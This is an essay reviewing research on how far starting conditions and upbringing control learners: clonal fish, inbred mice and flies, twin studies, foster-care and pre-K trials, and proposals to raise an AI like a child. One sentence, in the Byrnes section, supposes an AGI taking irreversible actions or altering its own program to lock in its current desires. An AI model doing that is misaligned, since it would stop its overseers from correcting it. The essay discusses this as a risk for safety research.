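In theory, a teacher who knows a simple learner's starting state and chooses all of its data can very precisely control what it learns. Biologists can get fairly close to this with animals. They raise genetically identical animals in the same conditions and measure how much they still differ. The method resembles studies of identical human twins, but biologists can produce many more genetically identical animals and control much more of the animals' lives.

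### Clonal fish separated at birth

The Amazon molly is a small, all-female freshwater fish that gives birth to clones of itself. A mother needs sperm from a male of a related species for her eggs to start developing, but the male's DNA does not enter them. The young need no parental care, so researchers can move each one to its own compartment the day it is born.

Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017), in *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, took twelve newborns from each brood. The mothers were sisters from a single brood. Four newborns lived apart from birth, four lived together for 7 days before separation, and four for 28 days. Once separated, the fish could not see or touch each other but still shared water, because complete isolation can make fish behave abnormally. At seven weeks old, each fish swam alone in a round tank on four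 different days, and the researchers measured how far it swam in five minutes.

They expected the fish isolated at birth to show little individuality. To test this, they used repeatability, the proportion of the variation in behaviour that comes from consistent differences between individuals:

$$R = \frac{V_{\text{among}}}{V_{\text{among}} + V_{\text{within}}}$$

$V_{\text{among}}$ is the variance of the fish's averages, and $V_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of each fish's scores around its average. If these are 4 and 2, repeatability is 4/(4 + 2), or about 0.67. If every fish had the same average, repeatability would be 0. Repeatability does not measure how large the differences between fish are. Fish with almost the same average speed can have high repeatability if each one swims very steadily.

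Repeatability was 0.35 for the fish isolated at birth (95% interval 0.13 to 0.52), 0.35 for those that spent a week together and 0.29 for those that spent four weeks together. The intervals overlap so much that there is no sign that early social contact made the fish more or less individual. Bierbach and colleagues add that the clones varied about as much as Atlantic mollies, which differ genetically, had in similar tests. This comparison between separate experiments is rough, but it suggests that having identical genes did little to narrow the range of behaviour.

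In May 2026, the same researchers published an *Author Correction* (Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf, 2026). Commenters on PubPeer, a website where scientists discuss published papers, had alerted them to a mistake, and they found they had assigned body sizes to the wrong fish. In the corrected analysis, smaller fish were slightly more active, an effect the original analysis had missed. The fish isolated at birth still differed consistently, and early company still made no detectable difference.

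### Seventy days of tracking

Those fish had seven weeks to become different. Laskowski, Bierbach and colleagues (2022) investigated when the differences begin in *The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish*. They photographed isolated fish every three seconds during daylight for their first 70 days, taking more than 900,000 photographs of each fish. They started with 40 newborns and obtained complete records for 26, from eight mothers.

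The repeatability of swimming speed was already 0.65 on the first day (95% interval 0.48 to 0.80). This is higher than in the earlier experiment, perhaps partly because the researchers used the median speed over each hour, which smooths out fluctuations that affect a five-minute test. The 0.65 is based on a single day's measurements, so on its own it can't distinguish a lasting disposition from a temporary state, such as stress after a rough transfer to the tank.

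The later records suggest that much of the difference lasted. Fish that swam faster in the first week tended to swim faster in the tenth. The differences also widened gradually over the ten weeks. Speed measured after the third week predicted a fish's speed five weeks later better than speed measured in the first three weeks did. Similarly, the share of red balls in a Pólya urn becomes a better predictor of the future share as more balls are drawn.

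Bierbach and colleagues suggested that individuality might be an "inherently unpredictable outcome" of development, but their experiment shows only that shared genes and rearing conditions were not enough to predict it. Someone who wanted slow swimmers could watch the cloned fish in Laskowski and colleagues' study for a week and keep the slow ones. This closed-loop steering would work fairly well even if nobody could have picked out those fish before birth.

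The differences extend to reproduction. Scherer, Ehlman and colleagues (2023), in *Reproductive individuality of clonal fish raised in near-identical environments*, followed 34 clones for 280 days and counted 2,522 offspring in 152 broods. Repeatability was 0.40 for offspring size and 0.18 for brood size. Some females consistently had larger young than others, even after the researchers accounted for brood size. Early behaviour did not predict reproduction directly, but fish that spent more time feeding in their first four weeks grew larger, and larger fish had larger young.

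In April 2026, an *Author Correction* (Scherer, Ehlman and colleagues, 2026) disclosed nine days of additional tests between the first four weeks and the breeding period. The researchers had recorded how the fish behaved in a new tank, with other fish and near an unfamiliar object. The early measurements of activity and feeding are unaffected, because they came before these tests. The researchers argue that the reproductive results also stand, because every fish went through the same procedure. That is reasonable, but a bold fish and a timid fish may experience the same test quite differently. Each female also shared a tank and food with a male during the breeding period, so the females' environments were less alike than those of the young fish.

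### How much comes from the mother

Laskowski and colleagues found no evidence that a fish's mother affected its swimming speed, but they had only about three fish per mother. In *Born This Way*, Gallagher, Perkes and colleagues (2026) tracked 107 clones from 13 mothers over four weeks, about eight per mother. They found that the mother's identity accounted for 66% of the variation in swimming speed, and consistent differences between siblings accounted for 6%. For time spent near a refuge in the tank, the mother's identity accounted for 2% of the variation and consistent differences between siblings for 27%.

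The 66% estimate is uncertain, with an interval from 37% to 89%. It may also include the effects of other things that siblings share, such as their date of birth, although the researchers adjusted for the time of year. The mothers' own behaviour did not predict that of their young. The researchers suspect other influences, such as hormones or the nutrients mothers put into their eggs.

After Gallagher and colleagues separated out the mother's share of the variation, the repeatability of swimming speed stayed below 0.2 until after the third week. In the earlier experiment, it had been above 0.4 throughout the first month. They think their larger number of mothers is a likely reason for the difference. If so, some of the apparent individuality on day one may have been differences between families, and 0.65 probably overestimates how much full siblings differ.

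If most of the variation in speed comes from something in the egg, a breeder who learned to measure it could control speed much more closely by choosing eggs. The clones' initial conditions include more than their genomes, and the researchers had not fixed all of them.

### Mice that share an enclosure

Freund and colleagues (2013) gave their animals much more freedom. Their paper, *Emergence of individuality in genetically identical mice*, appears with notes for students in Science in the Classroom's *New neurons stand out from the crowd*. They kept 40 four-week-old female mice from one inbred strain in a large, multi-level enclosure for three months. Each mouse carried a small transponder, and 20 antennas recorded where it went.

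The researchers scored each mouse by its roaming entropy, which is low for a mouse that stays in a few places and high for one that divides its time evenly among all the antennas. They kept a running total of each mouse's scores over four 24-day periods. The variance of these totals among the mice grew from 0.001 after the first period to 0.022 after the last.

That factor exaggerates how much the mice diverged, because even if each mouse had kept the same score throughout, its total would have quadrupled and the variance would have grown by a factor of 16. But then each mouse's score in the first period would also have predicted how fast its total grew, and no statistically significant link appeared. New differences therefore seem to have largely replaced the early ones. *Individual behavioral trajectories shape whole-brain connectivity in mice*, a later study, also supports real divergence.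 The average scores of its 38 mice grew further apart over 12 weeks, as some mice kept roaming widely and others settled down.

Mice that roamed more widely also grew more new neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation. The correlation was 0.46, so roaming accounted for about a fifth of the variation in new neurons. The review *What Is Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis Good for?* leaves open to what extent the new neurons cause the differences between mice.

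The mice shared an enclosure but had different experiences, because each chose where to go and met different companions on the way. In effect, each mouse made its own curriculum. Animals might therefore diverge more when they have more to choose from. In *Selective increases in inter-individual variability in response to environmental enrichment*, Körholz, Zocher and colleagues (2018) compared 40 mice in such an enclosure with 40 in standard cages and found that the mice in the enclosure varied more in some traits but not in all.

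### Chance in the wiring of a fly's brain

None of these experiments identified the original source of the differences. *A neurodevelopmental origin of behavioral individuality in the Drosophila visual system* (Linneweber, Andriatsilavo and colleagues, 2020) traced one kind of individuality in fruit flies to a particular group of brain cells. The researchers let each fly walk between two black stripes that it could see but not reach. Some flies walked almost straight back and forth, while others wandered. The flies kept their styles over time, and their scores on different days had correlations of about 0.75.

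The flies did not inherit their walking style. Offspring of the straightest walkers varied as much as offspring of those that wandered most, and the two groups' averages did not differ. Inbred flies were no more alike than ordinary ones.

These cells, the dorsal cluster neurons, carry visual information from one side of the brain to the other. As the brain develops, each cell extends a fibre to one of two regions. Neighbouring cells compete by exchanging signals, and small chance fluctuations determine which region each fibre reaches. Such random variation in molecular and cellular events as a body forms is called developmental noise. The random seed plays a similar role in machine learning, except that a programmer can set it.

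Because of this noise, the wiring is more lopsided in some flies than in others. Among 103 flies, those with more lopsided wiring walked straighter. The correlation between asymmetry and deviation from a straight path was −0.67, so asymmetry accounted for about 45% of the variation. The correlation vanished when Linneweber and colleagues silenced the neurons, and flies oriented themselves better when the team induced asymmetry. These interventions make the fly experiment much stronger evidence about causes than the correlations in fish and mice.

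### Which causes the designs can rule out

Genetic differences are unlikely to explain the results in any of the three animals, although none of the designs eliminates them. Mutations can arise even in clonal fish. Freund and colleagues estimated that new mutations in their mice amounted to only 8 to 12 single-letter differences across the genome, but other kinds of genetic variation may remain. The breeding test in flies is good evidence that inherited differences were not responsible for walking style.

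Differences in experience after birth are harder to exclude. The mice were four weeks old when they entered the enclosure, so they could already have received different care. *Natural variations in maternal behavior shape anxiety and hippocampal neurogenesis in offspring* reports that the behaviour of inbred mouse pups varies with the care their mothers give. The isolated fish had no such care and no direct contact with other fish, so social rank cannot explain their differences. But they may have encountered slightly different food, temperatures or chemical cues. Laskowski and colleagues acknowledge that something in the few hours between birth and the transfer to the tanks might explain even the differences on day one.

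The main candidate causes of individual differences before birth are what the mother puts into the egg, epigenetic differences (chemical changes that affect how cells use their genes without altering the DNA sequence) and developmental noise. The fish experiments can't separate these causes. Raising mothers alike reduces some differences between families, but siblings may still get different amounts of yolk. The fly experiment gives direct evidence for noise, but only for one behaviour in one species.

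Feedback could enlarge a small difference from any of these sources. For example, a fish that swims slightly more may find more food, which gives it the energy to swim even more. If the day-one differences are real, feedback after birth cannot have started them, but it could explain why they widened. No one tested this, for instance by feeding active and inactive fish the same amount. Differences already present at birth might also simply take weeks to show.

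But feedback does not enlarge every difference. In *Predator exposure early in life shapes behavioral development and individual variation*, Scherer, Laskowski and colleagues (2024) found that clones raised without a predator grew further apart in how long they fed but closer together in how much they swam. This suggests that one behaviour can be path-dependent while another behaviour in the same animal moves towards something like an attractor.

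### What remains under control

The researchers in these experiments could not control behaviour finely enough to produce a fish with a chosen swimming speed or a fly with a chosen walking style. But the animals varied only within limits typical of their species, and changes in the environment could shift the whole group's behaviour. Gallagher and colleagues exposed half of their fish to water from the tank of a predator that ate a small molly twice a week. On average, these fish swam more slowly and stayed closer to their refuge, but they differed from one another as much as the unexposed fish did. The researchers conclude that development produces an "acceptable range" of behaviour instead of a single type.

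The width of the range may also be adjustable. In the 2024 experiment by Scherer and colleagues, fish that could see a predator while feeding tended to behave more alike than fish that could not. This conflicts with the result of Gallagher and colleagues. Possible reasons are that Gallagher's fish only smelled the predator, and that Scherer's team separated the fish two weeks after birth and recorded them only at feeding times. Mellert, Williamson and colleagues found in *Genetic and Environmental Control of Neurodevelopmental Robustness in Drosophila* (2016) that both genes and temperature affect how variable some of the wiring is in flies. Breeders may therefore be able to reduce developmental noise even if they can't choose its result.

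Even very reliable development produces exceptions. *Asymmetric activity of NetrinB controls laterality of the Drosophila brain* describes a group of neurons that connect to only one side of the brain in about 95% of normal flies and to both sides in the rest. That is reliable enough for someone who needs most flies to have the usual wiring, but not for someone who needs it in every fly.

These experiments differ greatly from open-ended learning. The fish lived in bare tanks and had little to discover. Their swimming became more predictable as they aged, whereas an open-ended learner would keep producing novel behavior. Swimming speed is also not a measure of knowledge, and animals that develop different habits may still learn the same things. Forty mice can explore an enclosure by different routes and all learn where the water is, because it is in the same place for each of them.

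## Studies of human upbringing and the proposal to raise an AI like a child

Researchers can't raise cloned children in identical rooms, but they can study twins. Identical twins come from a single fertilised egg and so share their genes, while fraternal twins are genetically like ordinary siblings. Both kinds usually grow up in one home. By comparing how alike each kind is, researchers estimate how much of the variation among people is associated with their genes, how much with their homes, and how much with neither. Genes are part of a child's initial conditions, and the home provides the part of the curriculum that parents choose.

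### Dividing up the variation

The usual model divides the variation in a trait into three shares that add up to 1. $A$ is the genetic share, or heritability. $C$ is the shared environment, meaning everything apart from genes that makes children in the same family more alike. $E$ is the rest, which makes them differ. Identical twins have all of $A$ and $C$ in common. Fraternal twins have all of $C$ in common but only half of $A$. The correlations between twins should therefore be

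$$r_{\text{identical}} = A + C, \qquad r_{\text{fraternal}} = \tfrac{1}{2}A + C.$$

Solving these equations gives

$$A = 2(r_{\text{identical}} - r_{\text{fraternal}}), \qquad C = 2r_{\text{fraternal}} - r_{\text{identical}}, \qquad E = 1 - r_{\text{identical}}.$$

*Fifty Years of Twin Studies* (Polderman, Benyamin et al., 2015) combined virtually every twin study published between 1958 and 2012, covering 17,804 traits, from height to alcohol use. The average correlation was 0.64 for identical twins and 0.34 for fraternal twins. Heritability is therefore 2 × (0.64 − 0.34) = 0.60, and the shared environment accounts for 2 × 0.34 − 0.64 = 0.04 of the variation, which leaves 0.36 for everything else.

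Most twin studies don't use this shortcut. They fit a statistical model, and the average shares they report are somewhat different:

| Traits and method | Genes | Shared environment | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traits, from the twin correlations | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| All traits, as the studies reported | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| Cognitive traits, from the twin correlations | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
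| Cognitive traits, as the studies reported | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.35 |

The cognitive figures come from *Missing compared to what*, a critical review of heritability research. Polderman and colleagues think the two methods disagree because of how researchers choose their models. Twin correlations alone can't separate the effects of a shared environment from non-additive genetic effects, in which the effect of one gene depends on which others a person has. Researchers therefore usually include a shared-environment effect in their models only when the correlations suggest a positive one, which biases the averages.

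The variation that genes and a shared home don't explain is large, and estimates of it hardly change between methods. If a trait were scored like IQ, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and had the average twin correlation of 0.64, two strangers would differ by about 17 points on average, and identical twins raised together by about 10. Fixing both the genes and the home would remove only about 40% of the typical difference between two people.

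All of these numbers depend on assumptions. *Genetics of biologically based psychological differences* lists several, including that identical twins' environments are no more alike than those of fraternal twins, and that people don't choose partners who resemble them in the trait. The estimates also vary with the type of study. *The genetics of neuroticism* cites heritability estimates of 47% from twin studies and 22% from family and adoption studies. The reviewers who compared these estimates attributed the difference to non-additive genetic effects, which make identical twins alike but add little to the resemblance between most other relatives.

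Adoption studies separately test the effect of the shared environment, because adopted siblings share a home but not their genes. In *Heritability* (2025), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, reviews this evidence and finds that the home usually explains little of the variation in adult personality. Siblings raised apart are about as alike in personality as siblings raised together.

### Where the home matters more

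The averages hide large differences between traits. Byrnes points out that the heritability of a person's native language is zero. If everyone had the same DNA, native languages would vary just as much as they do now. Parents can determine a child's native language almost completely by deciding where the child grows up.

Religion and politics show a similar pattern. In the studies Byrnes cites, the family strongly influences which religion people belong to and which political party they identify with, but has much less influence on how conservative or liberal they are. People seem to take their affiliation from their surroundings and then adopt the views within it that suit them.

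Polderman and colleagues also found signs that the shared environment substantially influences conduct disorders (persistent aggression and rule-breaking), religion and spirituality, and education. Its reported share was 0.27 for traits they grouped under social values, compared with an average of 0.17. These results might encourage anyone hoping to give a learner good values, but some of these traits reflect childhood more than adulthood. Byrnes notes that most people decide whether to apply to college while they still live with their parents, who may also be paying. Across all traits, Polderman and colleagues found that the estimated influence of the shared environment falls after adolescence.

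### Turkheimer's gloomy prospect

*Three Laws of Behavior Genetics and What They Mean* (Turkheimer, 2000) sums up decades of results. The first law is that all human behavioural traits are heritable. The second is that growing up in the same family has a smaller effect than genes. The third is that genes and families together leave a substantial part of the variation in complex behaviour unexplained.

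Researchers call this last part the nonshared environment, a name that suggests events that happen to one child and not the other, such as having a different teacher. In 1987 the psychologists Robert Plomin and Denise Daniels proposed that such events explain why siblings differ so much. Many researchers then measured how differently parents, teachers and friends treated siblings. Turkheimer and Mary Waldron reviewed 43 of these studies. The nonshared environment accounted for around half of the variation in outcomes, but the measured differences typically accounted for less than 2%.

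Turkheimer's explanation is that even a shared event can make siblings different. Suppose two sisters live through the same divorce, and one becomes anxious while the other becomes independent. A twin study would count the divorce's effect in $E$ because it made them different. He argues that most of $E$ consists of such unsystematic effects, compounded by the equally unsystematic ways in which people come to have one experience and not another. Plomin and Daniels had raised this possibility, called it a "gloomy prospect" for research, and set it aside.

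If Turkheimer is right, parents can influence their children a great deal while having very little control over how they turn out. The divorce changed both sisters' lives, but nobody could have used it to produce an anxious child or an independent one.

The 2% figure doesn't establish this by itself, because a questionnaire about parental warmth may miss whatever matters. $E$ also includes things that are not experiences, such as measurement error, new mutations and random events in development like those found in cloned animals. If the same person's scores on two days correlate at only 0.85, measurement error alone makes up 0.15 of a remainder of 0.36. The evidence for Turkheimer's view is mostly that people have looked hard for systematic causes and not found them. In a later interview, *The Unbearable Incoherence of Heritability*, he said that both he and Plomin had tried and that "there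 was nothing there".

### Why these shares don't set a limit

A change to the home could have a large effect even if the home explains only 4% of the variation. Heritability describes differences across a population, not how any one person develops (Moore and Shenk, 2016). It also depends on what varies in that population. A home environment that no family in the study has tried contributes nothing to the variation, however powerful it might be.

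Suppose a trait has a variance of 100, of which genes account for 60, the shared environment for 4 and other factors for 36. A new parenting programme raises any child's score by 10 points, which is one standard deviation. If every family adopts it, every child's score rises by 10 and the three shares of the variance stay the same. If a random half of families adopt it, the variance rises by 25. The shared environment then accounts for 29/125 of the variance, or 23%, up from 4%, and heritability falls from 60% to 48%, although no one's genes have changed. A twin study done before anyone used the programme could not have detected its potential effect.

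Even 4% of the variance is not negligible, because the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. The homes in this example therefore differ by a standard deviation of 2 points. Moving a child from a home one standard deviation below average to one that is one standard deviation above would add 4 points, or 0.4 standard deviations of the trait, which many parents would consider worth a lot of effort.

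Byrnes makes both points, and adds that twin and adoption studies mostly cover ordinary middle-class homes in rich countries. They include few cases of severe neglect and few parents with rare skills. When adoptive families in rich countries raise children from very poor ones, the children's adult IQ rises. But the objection is no reason to expect a particular new upbringing to work. Testing that requires trying it on some children and not on others, preferably chosen at random.

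### Foster care in Bucharest

The Bucharest Early Intervention Project, which began in Romania in 2001, is the only randomised trial of foster care as an alternative to institutional care. *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* describes its design. The researchers recruited 136 children from six institutions, at an average age of 22 months, and drew names from a hat to decide which children would move to foster families they had found and trained. The others received the usual care. The researchers also followed 72 children of the same age who had never lived in an institution.

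Charles Nelson, Charles Zeanah and colleagues reported the main cognitive results in 2007. At four and a half, the foster children had an average IQ of 81, compared with 73 for the children who had received the usual care and 109 for those who had never lived in an institution. The foster children's 8-point advantage over the usual-care group is about half a standard deviation on the test's usual scale, which is large for an intervention, but they were still 28 points behind the children who had never lived in an institution. We can't attribute that whole gap to the institutions, because the third group came from families who had kept their children and may have differed in other ways.

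The trial formally ended at 54 months, when local authorities took over the foster care, but the researchers kept following the children. At 16, those in the foster care group were less irritable than those in the usual-care group, according to *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents*. So some benefit of a change made in the first three years of life seems to have lasted more than a decade.

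The comparison became less clean over time because the researchers had promised not to interfere with the usual care, and Romania was moving children out of institutions. *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression* reports that by about age 12, individual children had spent between 4% and 100% of their lives in an institution. The researchers' main analyses still kept every child in the group assigned by the draw. *Normalization of EEG activity among previously institutionalized children placed into foster care* explains that this makes the estimates conservative. For example, if foster care adds 10 points but half of the comparison group soon gets equally good family care, the measured difference will be only 5.

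Other problems could bias the results in either direction. Only 89 of the 136 children took part in a language assessment at about 18, according to *Psychosocial deprivation and receptive language ability*. *Interventions that address institutional child maltreatment*, a survey of the evidence, rated six reports from the project as raising "some concerns" about bias.

The review *Early stress exposure* also mentions a suggestion from the project that leaving the institution early may have been especially important. This would fit a sensitive period, a stage of development when an experience has stronger or more lasting effects than it would later. Machine learning researchers have since looked for similar periods in neural networks.

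The Bucharest evidence on timing is weaker than the evidence that foster care helped. Random assignment decided whether a child went to a foster family, but not at what age. A child who left at 30 months had usually also spent far longer in an institution than one who left at 12 months. The child who left later may have done worse because a sensitive period had closed, or because they had suffered more deprivation. Separating these explanations would require comparing children who experienced the same amount of deprivation at different ages.

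### Pre-kindergarten in Tennessee

Tennessee's public pre-kindergarten programme offers a year of schooling to four-year-olds from poor families. Schools with more applicants than places made offers by lottery. Kelley Durkin, Mark Lipsey and colleagues used these lotteries to study 2,990 children, and in 2022 published results up to sixth grade, when the children were about twelve.

In an earlier report from the same trial, children who had attended the programme were ahead at the end of the pre-kindergarten year. By the end of kindergarten, the other children had caught up. From third grade to sixth, children who had won an offer of a place scored lower on state tests than those who had not, and the difference was largest in sixth grade. They also had more disciplinary offences, worse attendance, and a greater need for special education.

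The lottery makes differences between the families an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show which feature of the programme did the harm. The comparison children were cared for at home or in other kinds of childcare, some of which may have suited them better. The result comes from one state's programme, so it doesn't show that early schooling is harmful in general.

The timing is the most worrying feature for someone designing a curriculum. An evaluator who tested the children at the end of the first year would have recommended the programme, and designers who planned all of the children's schooling around that result would have had no reason to check again. It took several years of follow-up to discover the negative effect, long after the lessons had ended.

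The Bucharest and Tennessee studies also differ in what they changed. The Bucharest foster families supplied something that nearly all children have and these children lacked, while the Tennessee pre-kindergarten classes added to lives that already contained family care, toys and conversation. Fixing a severe lack may have fairly predictable benefits because many different homes are good enough to fix it. Improving on an adequate upbringing is harder because the designer has to know what would be better than what the child would otherwise be doing.

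### Infants choose much of what they learn from

Even a parent who controls everything in a room doesn't control what an infant sees in it. *The Developing Infant Creates a Curriculum for Statistical Learning* (Linda Smith and colleagues, 2018) reviews studies in which infants wore head-mounted cameras. Very young babies can't move around, and often see the faces of people who lean over them. As babies grow, they see fewer faces and more hands and objects. A crawling baby mostly sees the floor, but sees the rest of the room after sitting up. A toddler holds a toy so close that it hides most other things, which makes it easier to tell which object a parent is naming.

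The order of these experiences depends on the child's body as well as on teaching. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) describe a widely held idea that the body provides a kind of curriculum in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*. Infants are short-sighted, and their muscles tend to move together, so they have fewer details to notice and fewer movements to try. As their sight and coordination improve, the task becomes harder without anyone adjusting it from outside.

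Children also switch between ways of learning. In an example from Dupoux and colleagues, a toddler with a new toy may try things at random, copy a friend, follow a parent's instructions, or stop and imagine what the toy could do. Each choice gives the child different information, which affects the next choice.

This makes the sequence of lessons very hard to fix in advance. If a parent puts two toys on the floor and the child picks up one or the other twenty times, there are $2^{20}$, or just over a million, possible sequences. The parent has ensured that the child will learn about these toys and not about kitchen knives. But which toy the child comes to know best may depend on which happened to be closer at the start, especially if familiarity makes a toy more attractive.

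Turkheimer makes a related argument about adults. People select and shape their own environments, so the environment is partly a result of the personality it helps to form. This also makes it harder to divide the twin results into "nature" and "nurture". If a gene makes a child enjoy books, and the books make the child knowledgeable, the knowledge counts as genetic in a twin study even though the child got it from reading.

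Some outcomes are still easy to control because every available choice leads to them. Dupoux and colleagues note that newborns can distinguish speech sounds from many languages. Between 6 and 12 months, they get better at distinguishing the sounds of their own language and worse at distinguishing others. A child in a Japanese-speaking home will hear Japanese whichever toy they pick up. Parents can control an outcome like this through the child's surroundings without controlling what the child does in them.

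### The child machine

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it, instead of writing one that simulates an adult's. This divided the work into two parts, the initial program and the teaching. He expected the teacher to be largely ignorant of what was going on inside the machine but still able to predict its behaviour to some extent.

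Bieger, Thórisson and Wang, in *Safe Baby AGI* (2015), turned the idea into a proposal for safety. Their argument starts from the same difficulty as Deutsch's, that nobody can prove in advance what a general intelligence will do. It runs roughly as follows:

1. An AGI has to adapt to situations that its designers did not foresee, so its later behaviour depends on its experience as well as its design.
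2. The designers can't predict all of that experience, so no proof about the initial program can guarantee that the system will be safe.
3. A new AGI will have little knowledge and few resources, which makes it relatively harmless, like a baby.
4. During this period its makers can decide what it learns, watch how it develops, and stop it if necessary.
5. The best hope for a safe AGI is therefore to educate it well.

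The AI's education would emphasise peaceful ways of achieving goals, the risks of aggression and the value of relationships. It would leave out warfare and other harmful skills, because the proposers think an AI is unlikely to consider using skills it has never learned. The makers would also let the system develop only as far as they are comfortable with, and revise its design based on what they observe. The proposal is therefore a form of closed-loop steering, at least while the system is young.

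Premise 3 fits poorly with the way most AI has developed since. Unlike a baby, a base model has absorbed material about warfare, deception and computer hacking before anyone begins to teach it how to behave. Bieger and colleagues recognised part of this problem when they warned that learning to read or getting access to the internet could give a system vast knowledge very quickly, which they wanted its makers to prevent. But a language model is trained on text first, so its teachers can't rely on its ignorance.

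Their comparison with people is also weak. They write that whether an AGI becomes a "good citizen" will depend largely on experience, upbringing and education, just as it does with humans. The twin evidence only partly supports this. Family background seems to affect conduct disorders and social values, but for most adult traits, differences between ordinary homes account for less of the variation than genes do, and less than the share that remains unexplained. If an AGI developed like a human, a teacher could give it a language and perhaps a religion, but would have much less influence over whether it was anxious or kind.

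### Byrnes on innate drives

Byrnes raises a more basic objection. He agrees that people learn their goals and preferences during their lives. But he argues that experience can shape values only through innate drives, so a good upbringing won't produce a good character in a learner with the wrong drives.

His argument rests on a hypothesis about the brain, which he sets out in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, last revised in January 2026. It holds that more than 90% of the human brain by volume, including the cortex, does nothing useful until it has learned something. In this account, the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, works from birth and rewards the learning parts for some results and not others. Byrnes imagines a bird that hatches able to recognise a good song but unable to sing one. It tries out sounds, keeps those that its innate circuitry rewards, and ends up with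 the song of its species. If that circuitry rewarded different sounds, the same practice would produce a different song.

He claims that all human desires, including those for friendship and justice, come directly or indirectly from such innate rewards. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he illustrates this with MuZero, a program that learned to play board games and video games by reinforcement learning. If its reward were always zero, it would keep making random moves forever, and no amount of experience would make it care about justice. He therefore thinks that anyone building an AGI that learns like a brain must write a suitable scoring rule, or reward function, and he says no one knows how to write one that would make the AGI care about people.

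Byrnes argues that affection isn't enough, citing people who have raised wolves or chimpanzees from birth as members of the family, sometimes with terrible injuries as a result. These stories are anecdotes, and a wolf differs from a child in intelligence as well as in its drives. But unlike studies of children, they involve animals that lack human drives.

The hypothesis also explains how genes can predict personality even though people learn their goals. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, Byrnes defends both beliefs, which many people think conflict. On his account, children try things out, and their drives, rather than their parents' training, determine which things they keep. Whatever their parents teach them, almost all children try being dishonest before they grow up and find out whether it suits them. Upbringing has more lasting effects on things that people might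 otherwise never try, such as an obscure hobby or living in a particular small town.

Byrnes expects the same of an AGI that continues to learn after its makers release it. Once its "childhood" ends, it will adopt whatever behaviour works best in the real world according to its reward function. He thinks childhood could still matter, however, because an AGI may take irreversible actions early on, or change its own program in a way that locks in the desires it has at the time.

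Byrnes also sees a practical problem with raising an AGI in a family. A machine that learned 1,000 times as fast as a person could go through twenty years of experience in about a week. If it also needed 1,000 hours of live conversation with people, that alone would take about six weeks. A competitor who skipped the conversation would finish much earlier. He suggests letting the machine learn social behaviour mainly from videos, which it could watch at high speed.

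### How the human evidence bears on both

The Bucharest results support Byrnes's view that drives and experience are both necessary. The children who remained in institutions presumably had the same kinds of drives as other children, but many did badly without enough care. These results don't count against his argument, because he doesn't claim that upbringing is unimportant.

The twin studies fit his account but can't test its central claim, because every child in them was human. Their drives may have differed in strength, but all the children could become attached to a parent and mind being disliked. The studies therefore measure how different homes affect learners with broadly similar drives, not how a learner without those drives would turn out. High heritability doesn't show that genes act through drives either, since genes could also affect memory, health, or how other people treat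 someone.

The neuroscience is also unsettled. Byrnes isn't sure how widely neuroscientists share his hypothesis. He says most evolutionary psychologists would probably reject it, because they think evolution built more specific abilities into the cortex. If they're right, his division between the part of the brain that learns and the part that rewards is too simple. His point about MuZero would still hold, because a program that learns only from rewards can't acquire a preference when every reward is the same.

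Language models are a harder case for Byrnes. A base model learns by predicting text, and it can imitate a kind or a cruel person without having anything like hunger or affection. A supporter of raising AI like a child could say that such a model gets its character from the text it was trained on. Byrnes largely accepts that imitation can make language models follow instructions sensibly. But he argues that it also limits them to roughly what humans already know how to do, so an AGI that can work things out for itself would need a different method. If he is wrong about that limit, his objection applies to fewer systems than he thinks.

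Dupoux and colleagues propose a machine that would need both drives and upbringing. It would learn by watching and by acting, and a built-in controller would determine when it does each and what data it learns from. Since nobody knows how to write this controller by hand, they suggest finding it by a process modelled on evolution. An inner loop would run a machine through a lifetime of learning, then an outer loop would score the result and adjust the next machine's controller and starting state.

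This might produce drives that help a machine benefit from a good upbringing, as evolution did in humans. But the outer loop needs a score, and the choice of score will determine which drives emerge. If the score rewards learning quickly and coping with new situations, the loop could select for curiosity and persistence but not for kindness.

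## Experiments that rerun or steer evolution

The outer loop that Dupoux and colleagues propose would do for machines roughly what natural selection did for animals. Biological evolution is the clearest known example of an open-ended process, and biologists can restart small parts of it from frozen samples. This lets them measure how often the same starting point leads to the same outcome, and how far a breeder can push a population towards a chosen outcome.

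### Gould's question

In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the history of life like a tape to some distant point, erasing everything after it, and letting it run again. He thought any replay would lead evolution "down a pathway radically different from the road actually taken" (quoted in *Contrasting effects of historical contingency on phenotypic and genomic trajectories*). On this view, human-level intelligence would probably not evolve a second time.

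Simon Conway Morris, another palaeontologist, argues in *Evolution* (2010) that evolution is predictable. His evidence is convergence, in which separate lineages independently evolve the same solution. For example, bacteria and archaea, two ancient groups of single-celled organisms, each evolved a motor that turns a whip-like tail.

Convergence is hard to interpret because it shows that a feature evolved at least twice, but not how many lineages could have evolved it and didn't. Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, adds that repetition can itself be a product of history. If a lineage's past has left it only a few ways to adapt, its descendants will repeatedly evolve the same adaptations.

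Microbes allow a more direct test. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount et al., 2018) describes parallel replay experiments, in which identical populations evolve side by side in identical environments. Researchers can also restart one population many times from each of several saved points in its history. If a trait evolves in 2 of 100 restarts from generation 300 but in 40 of 100 from generation 400, something that happened between those generations must have made the trait more likely.

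Ferguson and Lalejini (2026), in *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments*, call this percentage the population's potentiation. A potentiating event changes the potentiation, and may come long before the mutation that produces the trait. They note that replays are most useful for rare outcomes, because if all 50 runs from the original start produce the trait, there is no later event to look for.

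### Twelve populations of bacteria

In 1988, the biologist Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single clone. They were identical except for a neutral genetic marker in half of them. Every day, someone moves 1% of each population into fresh liquid, where it grows a hundredfold, which takes between six and seven doublings. The team freezes samples every 500 generations and can revive them at any time.

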